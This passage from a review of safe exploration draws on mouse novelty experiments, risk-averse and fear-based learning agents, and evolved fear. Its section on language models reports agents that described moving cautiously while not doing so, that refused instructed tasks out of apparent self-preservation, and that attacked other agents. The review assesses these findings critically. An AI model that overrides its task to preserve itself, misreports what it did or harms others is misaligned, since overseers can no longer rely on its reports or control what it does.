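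Gao and colleagues also explain why the need to look may never disappear. An agent learning an unknown reward can stop measuring once its estimate is accurate, but if the state keeps changing at random, an agent may have to keep checking even when it knows exactly how the world works. A deer that knows how dangerous lions are still has to look up, because the lions move. An exploration bonus that shrinks with every try is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent should check for a moving danger.

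### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask a mentor who already knows what is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. The agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked, and the small risks added by wrong guesses accumulate.

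The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The algorithm then asks for help at random moments, to learn the mentor's policy, and whenever its situation is too unlike any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is planning. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. The agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero as the planned number of steps grows.

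That result covered safety but not reward. Plaut and colleagues later covered both in their solution to the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Over T steps, in situations described by n numbers, their limits on the agent's total shortfall in reward and on its number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The next table shows what this means for a million steps, leaving out constants and slower-growing terms.

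| Numbers describing a situation, n | Share of steps with a question | Increase in T needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 16 times |
| 3 | 18 per cent | 256 times |
| 10 | 53 per cent | about 4 million times |

These figures come from an upper limit, so a real agent might ask less often. But they show why the guarantee is weak for an agent with a camera, whose situation takes thousands of numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

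The mentor has to know what to do in any situation where the agent asks, including situations that the mentor would have avoided. The mentor doesn't have to choose optimally, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is of little use if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to abandon the application.

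The agent must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The proof assumes that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly, which no existing method can do. The agent would not ask about a hazard that resembles something safe.

### Pausing teaches less than looking

An agent with no mentor can still do nothing when it is unsure. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining earns 0 and doesn't reveal what would have happened.

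They proved that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also proved that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average shortfall will shrink to zero, because the agent has nowhere safe to start learning. Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm.

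Abstaining therefore keeps the agent safe but doesn't stop it from censoring its own data. An animal waiting in a burrow gains more, because the predator outside may leave. An agent facing a fixed hazard gains from waiting only if it can observe the hazard while it waits.

### Separating looking from acting

The usual exploration bonus rewards an agent for acting, so the agent has to risk harm to learn about it. A safe action that takes little effort and only provides information would help the agent in the example of actions A and B, where the limit on harm prevented the 96 further tries needed to show that B was safe. If the agent could inspect B instead, and two inspections were as informative as one try, it could add B to its permitted actions after 192 inspections without having exceeded the limit. This works only if inspections are safe and measure the harm accurately. If inspecting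 is dangerous, as it is for guppies, the agent also needs an estimate of that hazard.

Designers of language-model agents have begun to separate looking from acting. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) gives the example of turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its other faces, which provides evidence for the next move without changing the puzzle. It argues that agents should have ways to prepare evidence before they commit to a decision.

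In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent explores its surroundings for a fixed number of steps before it receives a task, then uses what it learned to carry out the task. But it explores by taking ordinary actions, which could do permanent damage if some of them are irreversible. It also has to explore before it knows which decisions it will face, so it can't concentrate on the information that would affect them.

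*Read and Ignore* (2026) found that language-model agents often inspect records at the wrong time. The researchers placed agents in simulated public-service settings with files of records. Agents with no set task read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a piece of work or chose a task for themselves in only 19 per cent. Agents that had to write a summary produced a piece of work in 86 per cent of runs but read the records in only 50 per cent. Across all conditions, agents spent 27 per cent of their turns rereading files.

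A bonus for every look could make this worse by rewarding rereading. A bonus based on measuring value would instead encourage the agent to read the records before writing the summary, when they could still change it.

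## A model of mice exploring a new object

A mouse that meets an unfamiliar object usually visits it for a few seconds, retreats, and comes back later. Some mice soon treat the object as safe, and others never do. *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022) recorded this behaviour in detail. Shen and Dayan then built a learning agent with a hazard prior, an exploration bonus and an aversion to bad outcomes, and fitted it to each mouse.

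### Twenty-six mice and a toy

Each mouse first spent 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty square arena 60 centimetres wide. The researchers then taped an object near one corner, usually a toy building block, and gave the mouse 25 minutes a day with it for at least four days. The object provided no food and did no harm. Software tracked the mouse's nose, ears and tail from overhead video, and counted a visit whenever the nose or tail came within 7 centimetres of the object.

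In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the object with the tail behind, keeping the nose closer to it. Some later let the tail come closer than the nose, while others never did. Akiti and colleagues treat this change as a sign that the mouse has stopped assessing the danger and begun to engage with the object.

These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated strongly with its time there on the second (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). It had little relation to the mouse's time in that corner before the object arrived, so the mice differed in their response to the object, not in their liking for the corner.

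Nine other mice had already spent half an hour a day with the object in their home cages. They too first approached it with their tails behind them, but they soon exposed their tails and spent more time near the object. Mice therefore seem to check even a familiar object when it appears in an unexpected place, and unfamiliarity seems to delay the tail-exposed approach that follows.

Akiti and colleagues linked the differences to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice that released more dopamine there spent less time near the object. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region in 17 mice, those mice engaged with the object more than the 17 control mice given a sham operation. In the researchers' own model, dopamine sets the mouse's initial estimate of the threat, based on how conspicuous the object is. Over several visits, the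 mouse learns to expect this threat before it arrives, so its caution grows and then fades as nothing happens. If the expected threat passes a threshold while rising, the mouse stays away and stops learning.

### A nest, an object and an imagined predator

Shen and Dayan's model explains more of the behaviour, including how long visits last and how often they occur. It reduces the arena to a few states. The nest stands for everywhere away from the object. From there, the model mouse can stay put, make a cautious visit with its tail behind, or make a confident one with its tail exposed. A visit lasts two, three or four turns, and then the mouse retreats.

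The mouse also imagines that a predator may detect it during a visit, and that it will then either escape or die. It learns more per turn on a confident visit but is more likely to escape a predator on a cautious one. It plans with a Bayes-adaptive decision process, so its state includes its beliefs about the danger from predators.

The chance of detection rises with each turn at the object, as if the predator were gradually noticing the mouse, and resets when the mouse returns to the nest. Several short visits can therefore be safer than one long one. Let q₂, q₃ and q₄ be the extra danger that the second, third and fourth turns add (the first adds none). The chance of detection at the third turn is then

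h₃ = 1 − (1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

and the fourth turn multiplies in another factor of (1 − q₄). The mouse starts with a prior for each q, which works like a record of a detections and b quiet turns and puts q at a/(a + b). By Bayes' rule, a quiet two-turn visit adds 1 to the b for q₂. It provides no direct evidence about q₃ or q₄, but it makes longer visits look safer too, because q₂ is part of h₃ and h₄. This is how the model mouse works up from short visits to long ones.

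Suppose two mice both estimate q₂ at 25 per cent and q₃ and q₄ at 20 per cent. One has a flexible prior for q₂, equivalent to 1 detection in 4 turns, and the other has a firm prior, equivalent to 25 detections in 100 turns. Each mouse makes four quiet visits of two turns.

| Turn at the object | Chance of detection at first | After four visits, flexible prior | After four visits, firm prior |
|---|---|---|---|
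| Second | 25 per cent | 13 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Third | 40 per cent | 30 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Fourth | 52 per cent | 44 per cent | 51 per cent |

### A bonus that empties and refills

Since the object offers no reward, the model needs some other reason for the mouse to visit it. A full Bayesian treatment would calculate the value of information about possible rewards there, but this would add a great deal of computation. Shen and Dayan instead gave the mouse a pool of exploration bonus, G. On each turn at the object, the mouse collects a fraction ω of the pool, which then changes to

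G′ = (1 − ω)G + f

Here f is a constant refill, and the pool never exceeds its starting size, G₀. In the nest the mouse collects nothing, so the pool only refills. The refill stands for forgetting, or for the possibility that the object has changed.

The fraction ω is 1.1/G₀ on confident visits and 11 per cent lower on cautious ones. The first turn at the object therefore yields the same bonus regardless of the pool's size, but a larger pool lasts longer.

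The pool recovers, unlike the standard bonus, β/√n, so the mouse returns from time to time. The bonus is limited to what a full pool gives, so it cannot outweigh a danger greater than that, whereas UCB1's bonus keeps growing and eventually can.

### When the bonus runs out first

The two mice with different priors illustrate how a timid animal gets stuck. Suppose G₀ is 10, f is 0.2, and a mouse detected on a cautious visit loses 5 units on average, after allowing for the chance of escape. Each mouse makes two-turn visits with one turn away between them, and goes only if the bonus exceeds the expected loss. This version leaves out travel costs, the model's separate term for real rewards, and the value of learning about the danger.

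| | Bonus from a visit | Expected loss, flexible prior | Expected loss, firm prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first visit | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| After four visits | 1.16 | 0.63 | 1.20 |

After four visits, the mouse with the firm prior stays in the nest. Its estimate of the danger has fallen slightly, but its bonus has fallen much faster. Two more turns in the nest refill the pool enough for another visit, so the mouse settles into making occasional short visits. It would need 100 quiet visits to halve its estimate of q₂, whereas the mouse with the flexible prior needed only four.

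This is a partial form of self-censoring, because the mouse still collects a little evidence. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually engage, though it might take them a very long time. The experiment was too short to test this. The refill also explains why timid mice kept returning to an object they mostly avoided, which Akiti and colleagues' model did not address.

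### The worst fraction of outcomes

The model mouse's second source of caution is how it weighs outcomes. Most learning agents maximise the average outcome, but this one maximises conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average and the agent is risk-neutral. The lower α is, the more the agent focuses on the worst outcomes.

Suppose an action has ten equally likely outcomes, nine of +3 and one of −20, and refusing it is worth 0. The average outcome is 0.7, so a neutral agent accepts. An agent with α = 0.2 averages only the worst fifth of outcomes, the −20 and one +3, and refuses because the result is −8.5. An agent with any α below about 0.77 would also refuse.

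When a decision has several steps, an agent that applies the rule once, to the total outcome of a plan, may later depart from that plan. Shen and Dayan therefore used a nested version, which applies the rule again at every step of the Bellman equation.

### What separates brave mice from timid ones

Shen and Dayan sorted the 26 mice into three groups by their visits, then searched for the model settings that best reproduced each mouse's behavior. The model has nine adjustable numbers: a mean and a spread for each of the three hazard priors, α, the size of the pool and its refill rate.

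| Group | Mice | Behaviour | Fitted hazard prior | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Moved to confident visits, which later became less frequent | Flexible, with danger rising slowly | Higher |
| Intermediate | 5 | Moved to confident visits and kept up the time they spent on them | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Timid | 9 | Made only cautious visits | Firm, with danger rising steeply | Lower |

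The groups barely differed in how dangerous they expected the second turn to be. The average prior for q₂ was 0.22 in brave mice, 0.26 in intermediate mice and 0.28 in timid ones, which fits with every mouse beginning cautiously. The groups differed more in how fast they expected danger to rise after that and in how readily quiet visits changed their estimates.

The pool accounted for the timing of visits. Brave mice with a larger fitted pool kept up frequent visits for longer, and those with a faster refill returned sooner once their visits became less frequent. The model fitted some details poorly. For example, visits in the model can only get longer, but a few real mice shortened theirs.

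Shen and Dayan also fitted the model to the nine mice that already knew the object. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. The nine had lower and more certain hazard priors, and a smaller pool, than the brave mice in the main experiment (11 in this analysis). Familiarity had apparently reduced their fear of the object and their interest in it. Three had hazard priors close to zero, while the other six still expected enough danger to begin with cautious visits.

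### Two kinds of caution that look alike

The fits cannot distinguish a timid mouse that expects more danger from one that weighs the same danger more heavily. In the example with ten outcomes, an agent with α at 0.2 can multiply the probability of the worst outcome by up to five, so it treats a 10 per cent chance of −20 as if it were 50 per cent and values the action at −8.5. A neutral agent that believes the chance really is 50 per cent gives the action the same value, so both agents make the same choice.

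For every mouse, a more pessimistic prior with a milder aversion to risk fitted about as well as a more optimistic prior with a stronger aversion. Shen and Dayan checked their method on simulated mice whose parameters they knew. It recovered the size and refill rate of the pool well, but α and the hazard priors poorly. The poor recovery is unsurprising, since they were estimating nine parameters from only four or five summary statistics per mouse.

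Another reason to interpret the fitted α cautiously is that it was higher in the mice that knew the object than in the brave mice, although a lasting trait should not depend on which objects a mouse has encountered before. Shen and Dayan call this surprising and say they cannot verify that the difference is real. The fit may have attributed part of a difference in belief to α.

The model fitted the full range of behaviour equally well when α was fixed at 1 and only the priors varied, but not when all the mice had the same prior and only α varied. Some mice moved from two-turn visits to three-turn visits and never tried four. The model reproduces this only with a particular rise in danger at the fourth turn. Lowering α instead delays the move to confident visits and, if α is low enough, prevents it.

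The comparison favours the priors partly because they have six adjustable numbers, whereas α is a single number. It shows that differences in risk aversion alone cannot explain the behaviour within this model, but it does not show that mice are neutral about risk.

### What the reviewers disputed

One reviewer of *Risking your Tail*, the first public version of Shen and Dayan's paper, argued that the model was still only a hypothesis. The reviewer said the experiment was so simple that many processes could produce the same visits, perhaps without any of the model's calculations. Shen and Dayan agreed that the mice might be following a ready-made habit that produces the same behaviour. In the revised abstract, they described brave mice only as "potentially more risk neutral" and removed a comparison with anxiety and depression.

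The same reviewer asked which other models would fit. Shen and Dayan replied that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration, and that removing any part of their own model except risk aversion made some mice hard to fit. They had not compared their model directly with Akiti and colleagues' because their own covers more features of the visits. But both models predict which mice will engage, so a comparison on that point seems possible.

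The reviewer also doubted that the mice regarded the arena as harmless. Shen and Dayan answered that the mice spent much less time in the centre once the object was there, so they were probably avoiding the object itself. This is evidence that the object changed their behaviour, but it does not show how safe they thought the arena was beforehand.

Shen and Dayan designed the pool by hand to stand in for the value of information, so its fit to the mice's behavior doesn't show that a learning agent would develop such a bonus by itself. The model also measures time inconsistently, with one turn representing 30 seconds when timing a mouse's move from one phase to the next but 1.5 seconds when measuring the length of a visit.

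The lack of a real predator matters most for anyone who wants to use the model as a guide to safe exploration. The simple update, adding 1 for each quiet turn, works only because no predator ever detects the mouse. After a detection, the mouse would have to work out which turn's danger was responsible, and there is usually no equally simple rule for that. The experiment therefore tests how caution fades when nothing happens, but not how it should return after an attack.

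### Which caution evidence removes

A designer needs different remedies for the two sources of caution. Suppose two agents consider the action with outcomes of +3 and −20. The first is neutral but pessimistic, and puts the chance of −20 at 50 per cent, as firmly as if it had seen 5 bad outcomes in 10. The second has α at 0.2 and puts the chance at 10 per cent, as if it had seen 1 bad outcome in 10. Both refuse the action but can watch other agents try it.

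The two agents still behave alike if every trial they watch turns out well. After 90 such trials, the first puts the chance of a bad outcome at 5 per cent. The second puts it at 1 per cent but weights it as if it were 5 per cent, so both value the action at 1.85 and accept. The mice also met only reassuring evidence, which may be partly why the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

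The agents diverge if the true chance is 10 per cent and the trials reflect it. The first agent's estimate falls towards 10 per cent, and after about 120 trials it accepts. The second agent's estimate was right from the start, so it keeps refusing. Shen and Dayan proposed a series of environments to separate the two causes in animals, because risk aversion still affects behaviour after learning is complete. In this example, the test works only if some danger remains.

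A designer who mistakes one cause of timidity for the other can make an agent less safe. If an agent is timid because of a pessimistic prior, raising α may make it explore more, but it will also accept more of the dangers it has estimated correctly. Giving it evidence, or making its prior more flexible, avoids this. A designer who wants caution to last should put it in the objective, because a prior's effect fades over a long quiet period. Shen and Dayan point out that a sophisticated predator could exploit this by waiting until the prey's estimate of the danger had settled.

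## Adding fear to learning agents

A hazard prior weakens with uneventful experience, but an agent can also keep a record of punishments that later rewards do not overwrite. Mahajan and colleagues, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built such an agent with two learners. One is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds rewards and punishments together. The other learns only from punishments and predicts how much pain will follow from each state. Psychologists call the second learner's reactions Pavlovian, meaning that they are automatic responses to a cue, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove.

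The agent combines the two when it chooses an action:

score = (1 − ω) × ordinary value + ω × fear

The fear term applies only to actions that withdraw from danger. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and when it is 0 the agent is an ordinary learner.

A designer can fix ω or let it follow recent surprise. In the flexible version, the agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors, the differences between what it expected and what happened. It then sets

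ω = min(1, κΩ)

where κ is a constant. If κ is 2 and recent errors average 0.3, ω is 0.6. Once the errors shrink to 0.05, ω falls to 0.1, and the ordinary learner takes over most of the decision.

Mahajan and colleagues tested both versions in a grid with painful cells between the start and a goal. The goal was worth 1, each painful cell subtracted 0.1, and one move in ten went sideways by chance. Over 1,000 attempts, agents with ω fixed at 0.5 suffered less pain than those with ω at 0.1 but took more steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because fear kept it away from the goal and each attempt lasted until it reached the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 because the random sideways moves kept leading to outcomes it hadn't predicted.

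The researchers searched for a good value of κ in each grid, so the results show that a suitable value exists, but not that an agent in a new place would have it. The flexible agent also began without fear, because Ω and its predictions of pain both started at zero. It had to be hurt before it could be afraid, so its fear would come too late to prevent a fatal first injury. Shen and Dayan's model mice were cautious on their first visit because they had a hazard prior.

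The agent knew in advance which moves counted as withdrawal because it had practised in the same grid with the rewards removed. One reviewer objected that an agent would meet a vast amount of danger during such practice. Mahajan and colleagues treat the practice as a stand-in for evolution.

In a T-shaped maze, strong fear led agents to settle for the smaller of two rewards. The left arm held the small reward, and the right arm held a larger one behind a patch of painful cells. The right arm was slightly better after allowing for pain and delay. An agent without fear reached the two rewards about equally often. The larger reward could not erase a fearful agent's memory of pain, because the punishment learner never receives rewards.

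### How much protection a bias gives

A reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* objected that a weighted sum isn't strictly safe, because a large enough reward will still lead the agent to its death. The reviewer also suspected that an ordinary learner with larger punishments would behave the same way.

A single choice supports both points. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward R through pain worth 1, and turning back is worth 0. The agent's fear of the corridor is also 1. Going on scores (1 − ω)(R − 1) and turning back scores ω, so the agent prefers to go on if

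R > 1/(1 − ω)

The reward must exceed 2 when ω is 0.5, and 10 when ω is 0.9. An ordinary learner that multiplies every punishment by 1/(1 − ω) has the same threshold. In this choice, fixed fear therefore has the same effect as a larger punishment, and a big enough reward outweighs any finite punishment.

Flexible fear can do more, because it lowers the threshold as the agent becomes less surprised, from 10 when ω is 0.9 to about 1.7 when ω is 0.42. But surprise is a poor measure of danger. A hazard that always does the same harm soon stops surprising the agent, so ω falls even though the danger remains. A harmless reward that appears at random keeps ω high.

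Mahajan and colleagues replied that the separate memory protects the agent up to a point, because successful avoidance doesn't overwrite it. They agreed that ruling out dangerous branches of a plan could work better in some situations. They also accepted that an ordinary learner with heavier punishments, or one that maximises conditional value at risk, might behave similarly. Their final version doesn't argue that a separate fear system is necessary. They suggest that such a system may be how the brain gives punishments more weight.

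### Touching jellyfish in virtual reality

To look for flexible fear in people, the same team put 28 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets and showed them jellyfish of four colours. On each trial, the person had to touch the jellyfish or pull back. For each colour, the right choice led to a painful electric shock 20 per cent of the time and the wrong choice 80 per cent of the time, except that two of the colours were uncontrollable for the first 120 of the 240 trials and gave a shock half the time whatever the person did.

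If fear rises with uncertainty, people should withdraw too readily at first and less so later. Simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect. The early bias towards withdrawal came close to significance (p = 0.0504), but the predicted decline did not (p = 0.76).

The researchers then fitted four learning models, each extending the one before. The scores below estimate how well each model predicts data left out of the fit, and lower scores are better.

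| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Plus a constant leaning towards one action | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| Plus fixed fear | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Flexible fear in place of fixed fear | 7,864 | 12,206 |

Adding flexible fear to the model clearly improved the fit, whereas adding fixed fear hardly did. However, the uncontrollable trials always came first and fitted ω falls over the session, so the flexible model could also be capturing caution that wore off with practice. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would make some colours less predictable in the second half. The volunteers also had nothing to gain except fewer shocks, so the experiment doesn't show how people trade reward against danger.

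### Predicting a catastrophe before it happens

Machine-learning researchers had already tried a separate learner for danger, for a different reason. An animal that avoids a place may never find out that the danger there has gone, but a neural network can forget the danger, as Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues explained in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Once the agent avoids a danger, its new experience contains few examples of it. Further training gradually overwrites what the network learned, and the agent walks into the danger again.

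Their remedy was a second network, F, that estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps separate stores of dangerous and safe states and draws half of each training batch from each store, so it never runs out of examples of danger. The agent then learns from

target = usual target − λ · F(s′)

where s′ is the next state and λ sets how much predicted danger counts.

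In one test, an agent earned more the higher it stood on a hill but fell off and died if it went too far. The standard agent learned to stay near the top, but then went back to always moving uphill and kept dying as long as training continued. The agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes to the standard agent more often did not help.

The fear model also had to predict danger early enough. When agents balanced a pole on a cart, a model that looked only five steps ahead sometimes detected the danger too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps. The method raised scores on three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, the agent lost lives about as often as before.

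They proved that the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that an agent following the best policy is in a danger zone and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With λ at 40, as in the hill task, and ε at 1 per cent, the loss could be as large as 0.4. The guarantee is therefore useful only where the best policy almost never leads into a danger zone, which is not the case for a bird that has to feed in the open.

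The driving agent in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has to perform well while keeping its average predicted fear within a set limit. Risks count toward this limit even when they happen to do no harm. The limit is only as reliable as the fear model's predictions, because dangers the model misses don't count toward it.

### A mouse and a simulated mouse in the same maze

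In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared learning agents with live animals facing the same kind of threat. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena with obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. The robot headed for a mouse whenever it could see one and otherwise searched places hidden from its view. When it caught a mouse, it delivered a puff of air as punishment.

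The researchers simulated the arena and trained an agent in it with TDMPC-2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead using a learned model of the world. The agent moved at a speed scaled to the mice's and could detect the robot only when it was in view. The team later modified the agent to make it more cautious.

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86 per cent | about 80 per cent | not reported |
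| Share of the arena visited | 77 per cent | 21 per cent | not reported |
| Waited near the start | 28 per cent of runs | never | 32 per cent of runs |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 21 per cent | 86 per cent |

The mice and the original agent succeeded about equally often but behaved very differently. About 70 per cent of the mice's routes followed the walls, and none of the agent's did. When they couldn't see the robot, mice often paused at the entrance or behind obstacles, a form of vigilance. The agent went straight for the goal. A mouse avoided the robot after one puff, but the agent typically needed several.

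Han and colleagues conclude that learning agents lack an instinct for self-preservation, but the rewards they chose could also explain the agent's lack of caution. The agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the robot caught it. With a 20 per cent chance of capture, the expected reward for setting out was 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, compared with 0 for staying put. The agent should therefore have set out at any risk below 50 per cent. Han and colleagues made the reward and penalty equal in size because the water and the air puff used with the mice were both mild, but the mice may have responded to the robot as they would to a predator that kills.

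The stakes may not explain everything, though. Each step took a quarter of a second, and the discount factor was 0.995, so doubling a run from 7 steps to 14 reduced the value of the outcome by only about 3 per cent. A slower route would have been worth taking even at these stakes if it had cut the chance of capture from 20 per cent to below 19 per cent. At the mice's success rate, a 14-step run would have been worth about 0.67, compared with about 0.58 for the agent's own runs. Either waiting protects less in the simulation than in the arena, or the agent settled on a tolerable route without finding a better one.

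### Teaching the agent to wait

The first modification gave bad experiences more weight in training. Many agents store their experiences and train on random samples of them. Han and colleagues tried filling a fixed share of each sample with bad experiences, and a share of one half worked best in short runs. In longer runs, they relied mainly on multiplying the penalty for each bad experience by 200.

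The paper compares this change to trauma, but it is a large increase in the penalty for danger. With capture at −200 and the goal at 1, an agent should set out only if the risk of capture is below about 0.5 per cent. The change made the agent take more varied routes and keep closer to the walls, which supports the view that the original reward values were part of the problem. By contrast, a standard method that replays the most informative experiences more often had sped up learning but barely changed the agent's behaviour.

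The agent still didn't wait. Han and colleagues next penalised every surprising state, but this did not produce waiting either, perhaps because it also discouraged moves from danger to safety. They then penalised states in which the choice of action makes a large difference. The new learning target was

r + γ · [Q(s′, π(s′)) − c · Var Q(s′, a)]

where Q(s′, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in the next state s′, and π(s′) is the action that the agent's policy would choose there. Var is the variance of the estimates over 400 sampled actions and five networks, and c was 0.1 or 0.2.

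If half the actions next to the robot are worth 1 and half are worth −1, the variance is 1 and the penalty is 0.1 or 0.2. The penalty is close to zero behind an obstacle, where every action is worth about the same, so the agent has a reason to stay there. If the bad actions next to the robot are worth −200 instead of −1, the variance rises to about 10,000. The researchers capped it at 1,000, which still gives a penalty of at least 100, far more than the goal is worth.

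The penalty does not always match the danger. A state in which every action leads to capture has no variance across actions, so it receives no penalty beyond its low value. A junction with one safe exit and several fatal ones is penalized for its high variance even if the agent knows which exit is safe.

With both changes, the agent waited about as often as the mice and took about as long, and the overlap between the places it visited and the places they visited rose from 21 to 86 per cent. But the overlap measures only whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often or why. An agent that wandered over the whole arena would also have visited every place the mice did. The researchers ran two modified agents, one for each value of c. If they pooled these runs to calculate the overlap, the pooling could explain part of the increase.

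The modified agent behaved like a mouse, but Han and colleagues give no success rate for it, so their results do not show that it was caught less often than the original. They also found that training was unstable and that cautious behaviour emerged only with particular settings. They describe the method as a proof of concept.

### Language models in lethal places

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced, steer the simulated mouse. The model entered the arena without waiting, even when it wrote that it was moving cautiously. This mismatch may be weak evidence about its reasoning, because the model may have copied the cautious tone of a sample answer in its instructions, which was about avoiding obstacles and keeping away from possible predators. The instructions were also to make one small move at a time, with no mention of waiting.

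Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o and some newer ones, in a grid where agents use energy and die when it runs out. In one task, they told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe path, while others had to cross poison, with a warning in their instructions that stepping on it would soon kill them.

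Seven of the eight models always followed the instruction when the path was safe. When the path was poisoned, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83 per cent of runs. The other four, including GPT-4o, complied in a third of runs. GPT-4o made about 11 sideways or backward moves per run near the poison, compared with none on the safe path.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the models that complied advanced only about 7 cells through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests they died before reaching the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to go on.

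The wording of the instructions also mattered. When GPT-4o was starving beside another starving agent, it attacked that agent in 83 per cent of trials. Adding one sentence, which told it that it was a player in a simulation game, cut this to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. A fear that depends on one line of text would be an unreliable safety measure. A strong drive to survive is also hazardous. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a model's tendency towards self-preservation.

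All of these tests described the threat in the instructions, so the results show how models respond to a stated risk, but not how they explore when they have to discover the danger themselves.

### Fear that evolves

Mahajan and colleagues' agent developed fear from punishments it survived. Natural selection can produce fear of a danger that no individual survives, because animals without that fear leave fewer offspring. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated this process with up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each newborn started with an untrained neural network and learned to move by reinforcement learning. It inherited only the weights in its reward function, with small random changes.

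Four things contributed to a prey animal's reward: eating, moving, seeing other prey and seeing a predator. The last contributed

0.1 × w × closeness

where closeness runs from 0, for no predator in range, to 1, for contact. A negative w works as fear. If w is −20 and closeness is 0.5, the prey loses 1 unit of reward at every step until it gets away. The weights started near zero, so the first prey were almost indifferent to predators.

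After more than 470 generations of prey, fear was dominant in three of five runs. In the other two, most prey found the sight of a predator rewarding. They also found the sight of other prey strongly rewarding, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made it less necessary for individuals to avoid predators.

Both strategies could coexist in one population. In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One formed larger groups and had little fear, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the other.

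Fear also depended on how dangerous the predators were and how much food there was. Fear was stronger when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey from a wider range of angles. When food grew back fastest, most prey evolved an attraction to predators, but this result comes from only 5 of 13 runs because extinctions were common.

The researchers then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy on contact. Prey needed between 20 and 30 units to reproduce, so a fall was serious, but some prey survived three or four falls. The prey did not evolve a fear of pitfalls, and in all five runs where the population survived, they came to find the sight of a pitfall rewarding.

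Pitfalls probably failed to produce fear because food collected around them, so agents drawn to them ate more, although many died there. Brown's gerbils likewise left more seeds in dangerous trays, which made those trays the richest places for any animal willing to take the risk. The experiment's predators differed from its pitfalls in several ways at once, and any of these differences could explain why only the predators produced fear. Predators moved, killed any prey they caught, and became more numerous when prey were plentiful.

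A designer could use a similar process to give agents a hazard prior without writing one by hand, and the deaths would happen only in simulation. But selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be caution. Two of the five populations evolved an attraction to the animals that ate them, so the designer would have to check what had evolved before using it. The pitfall result also suggests that selection may not produce fear of a hazard that does limited damage and lies close to something valuable.

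### Rewarding an agent for keeping its reserves up

An agent can also learn to avoid predators without a reward term for them. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) created ForageWorld, a landscape of 96 by 96 cells. The agent sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. Cows provide food but become scarce where the agent has eaten, and lakes provide water. Predators near the food chase any agent they see. The agent recovers energy only by sleeping, and it cannot move while asleep. It dies if its health reaches zero.

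At each step, the agent receives

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

Each sign is 1 if that reserve is above 5 (about half its maximum) and −1 if it is below. When all four reserves are above 5, the reward is 0.5.

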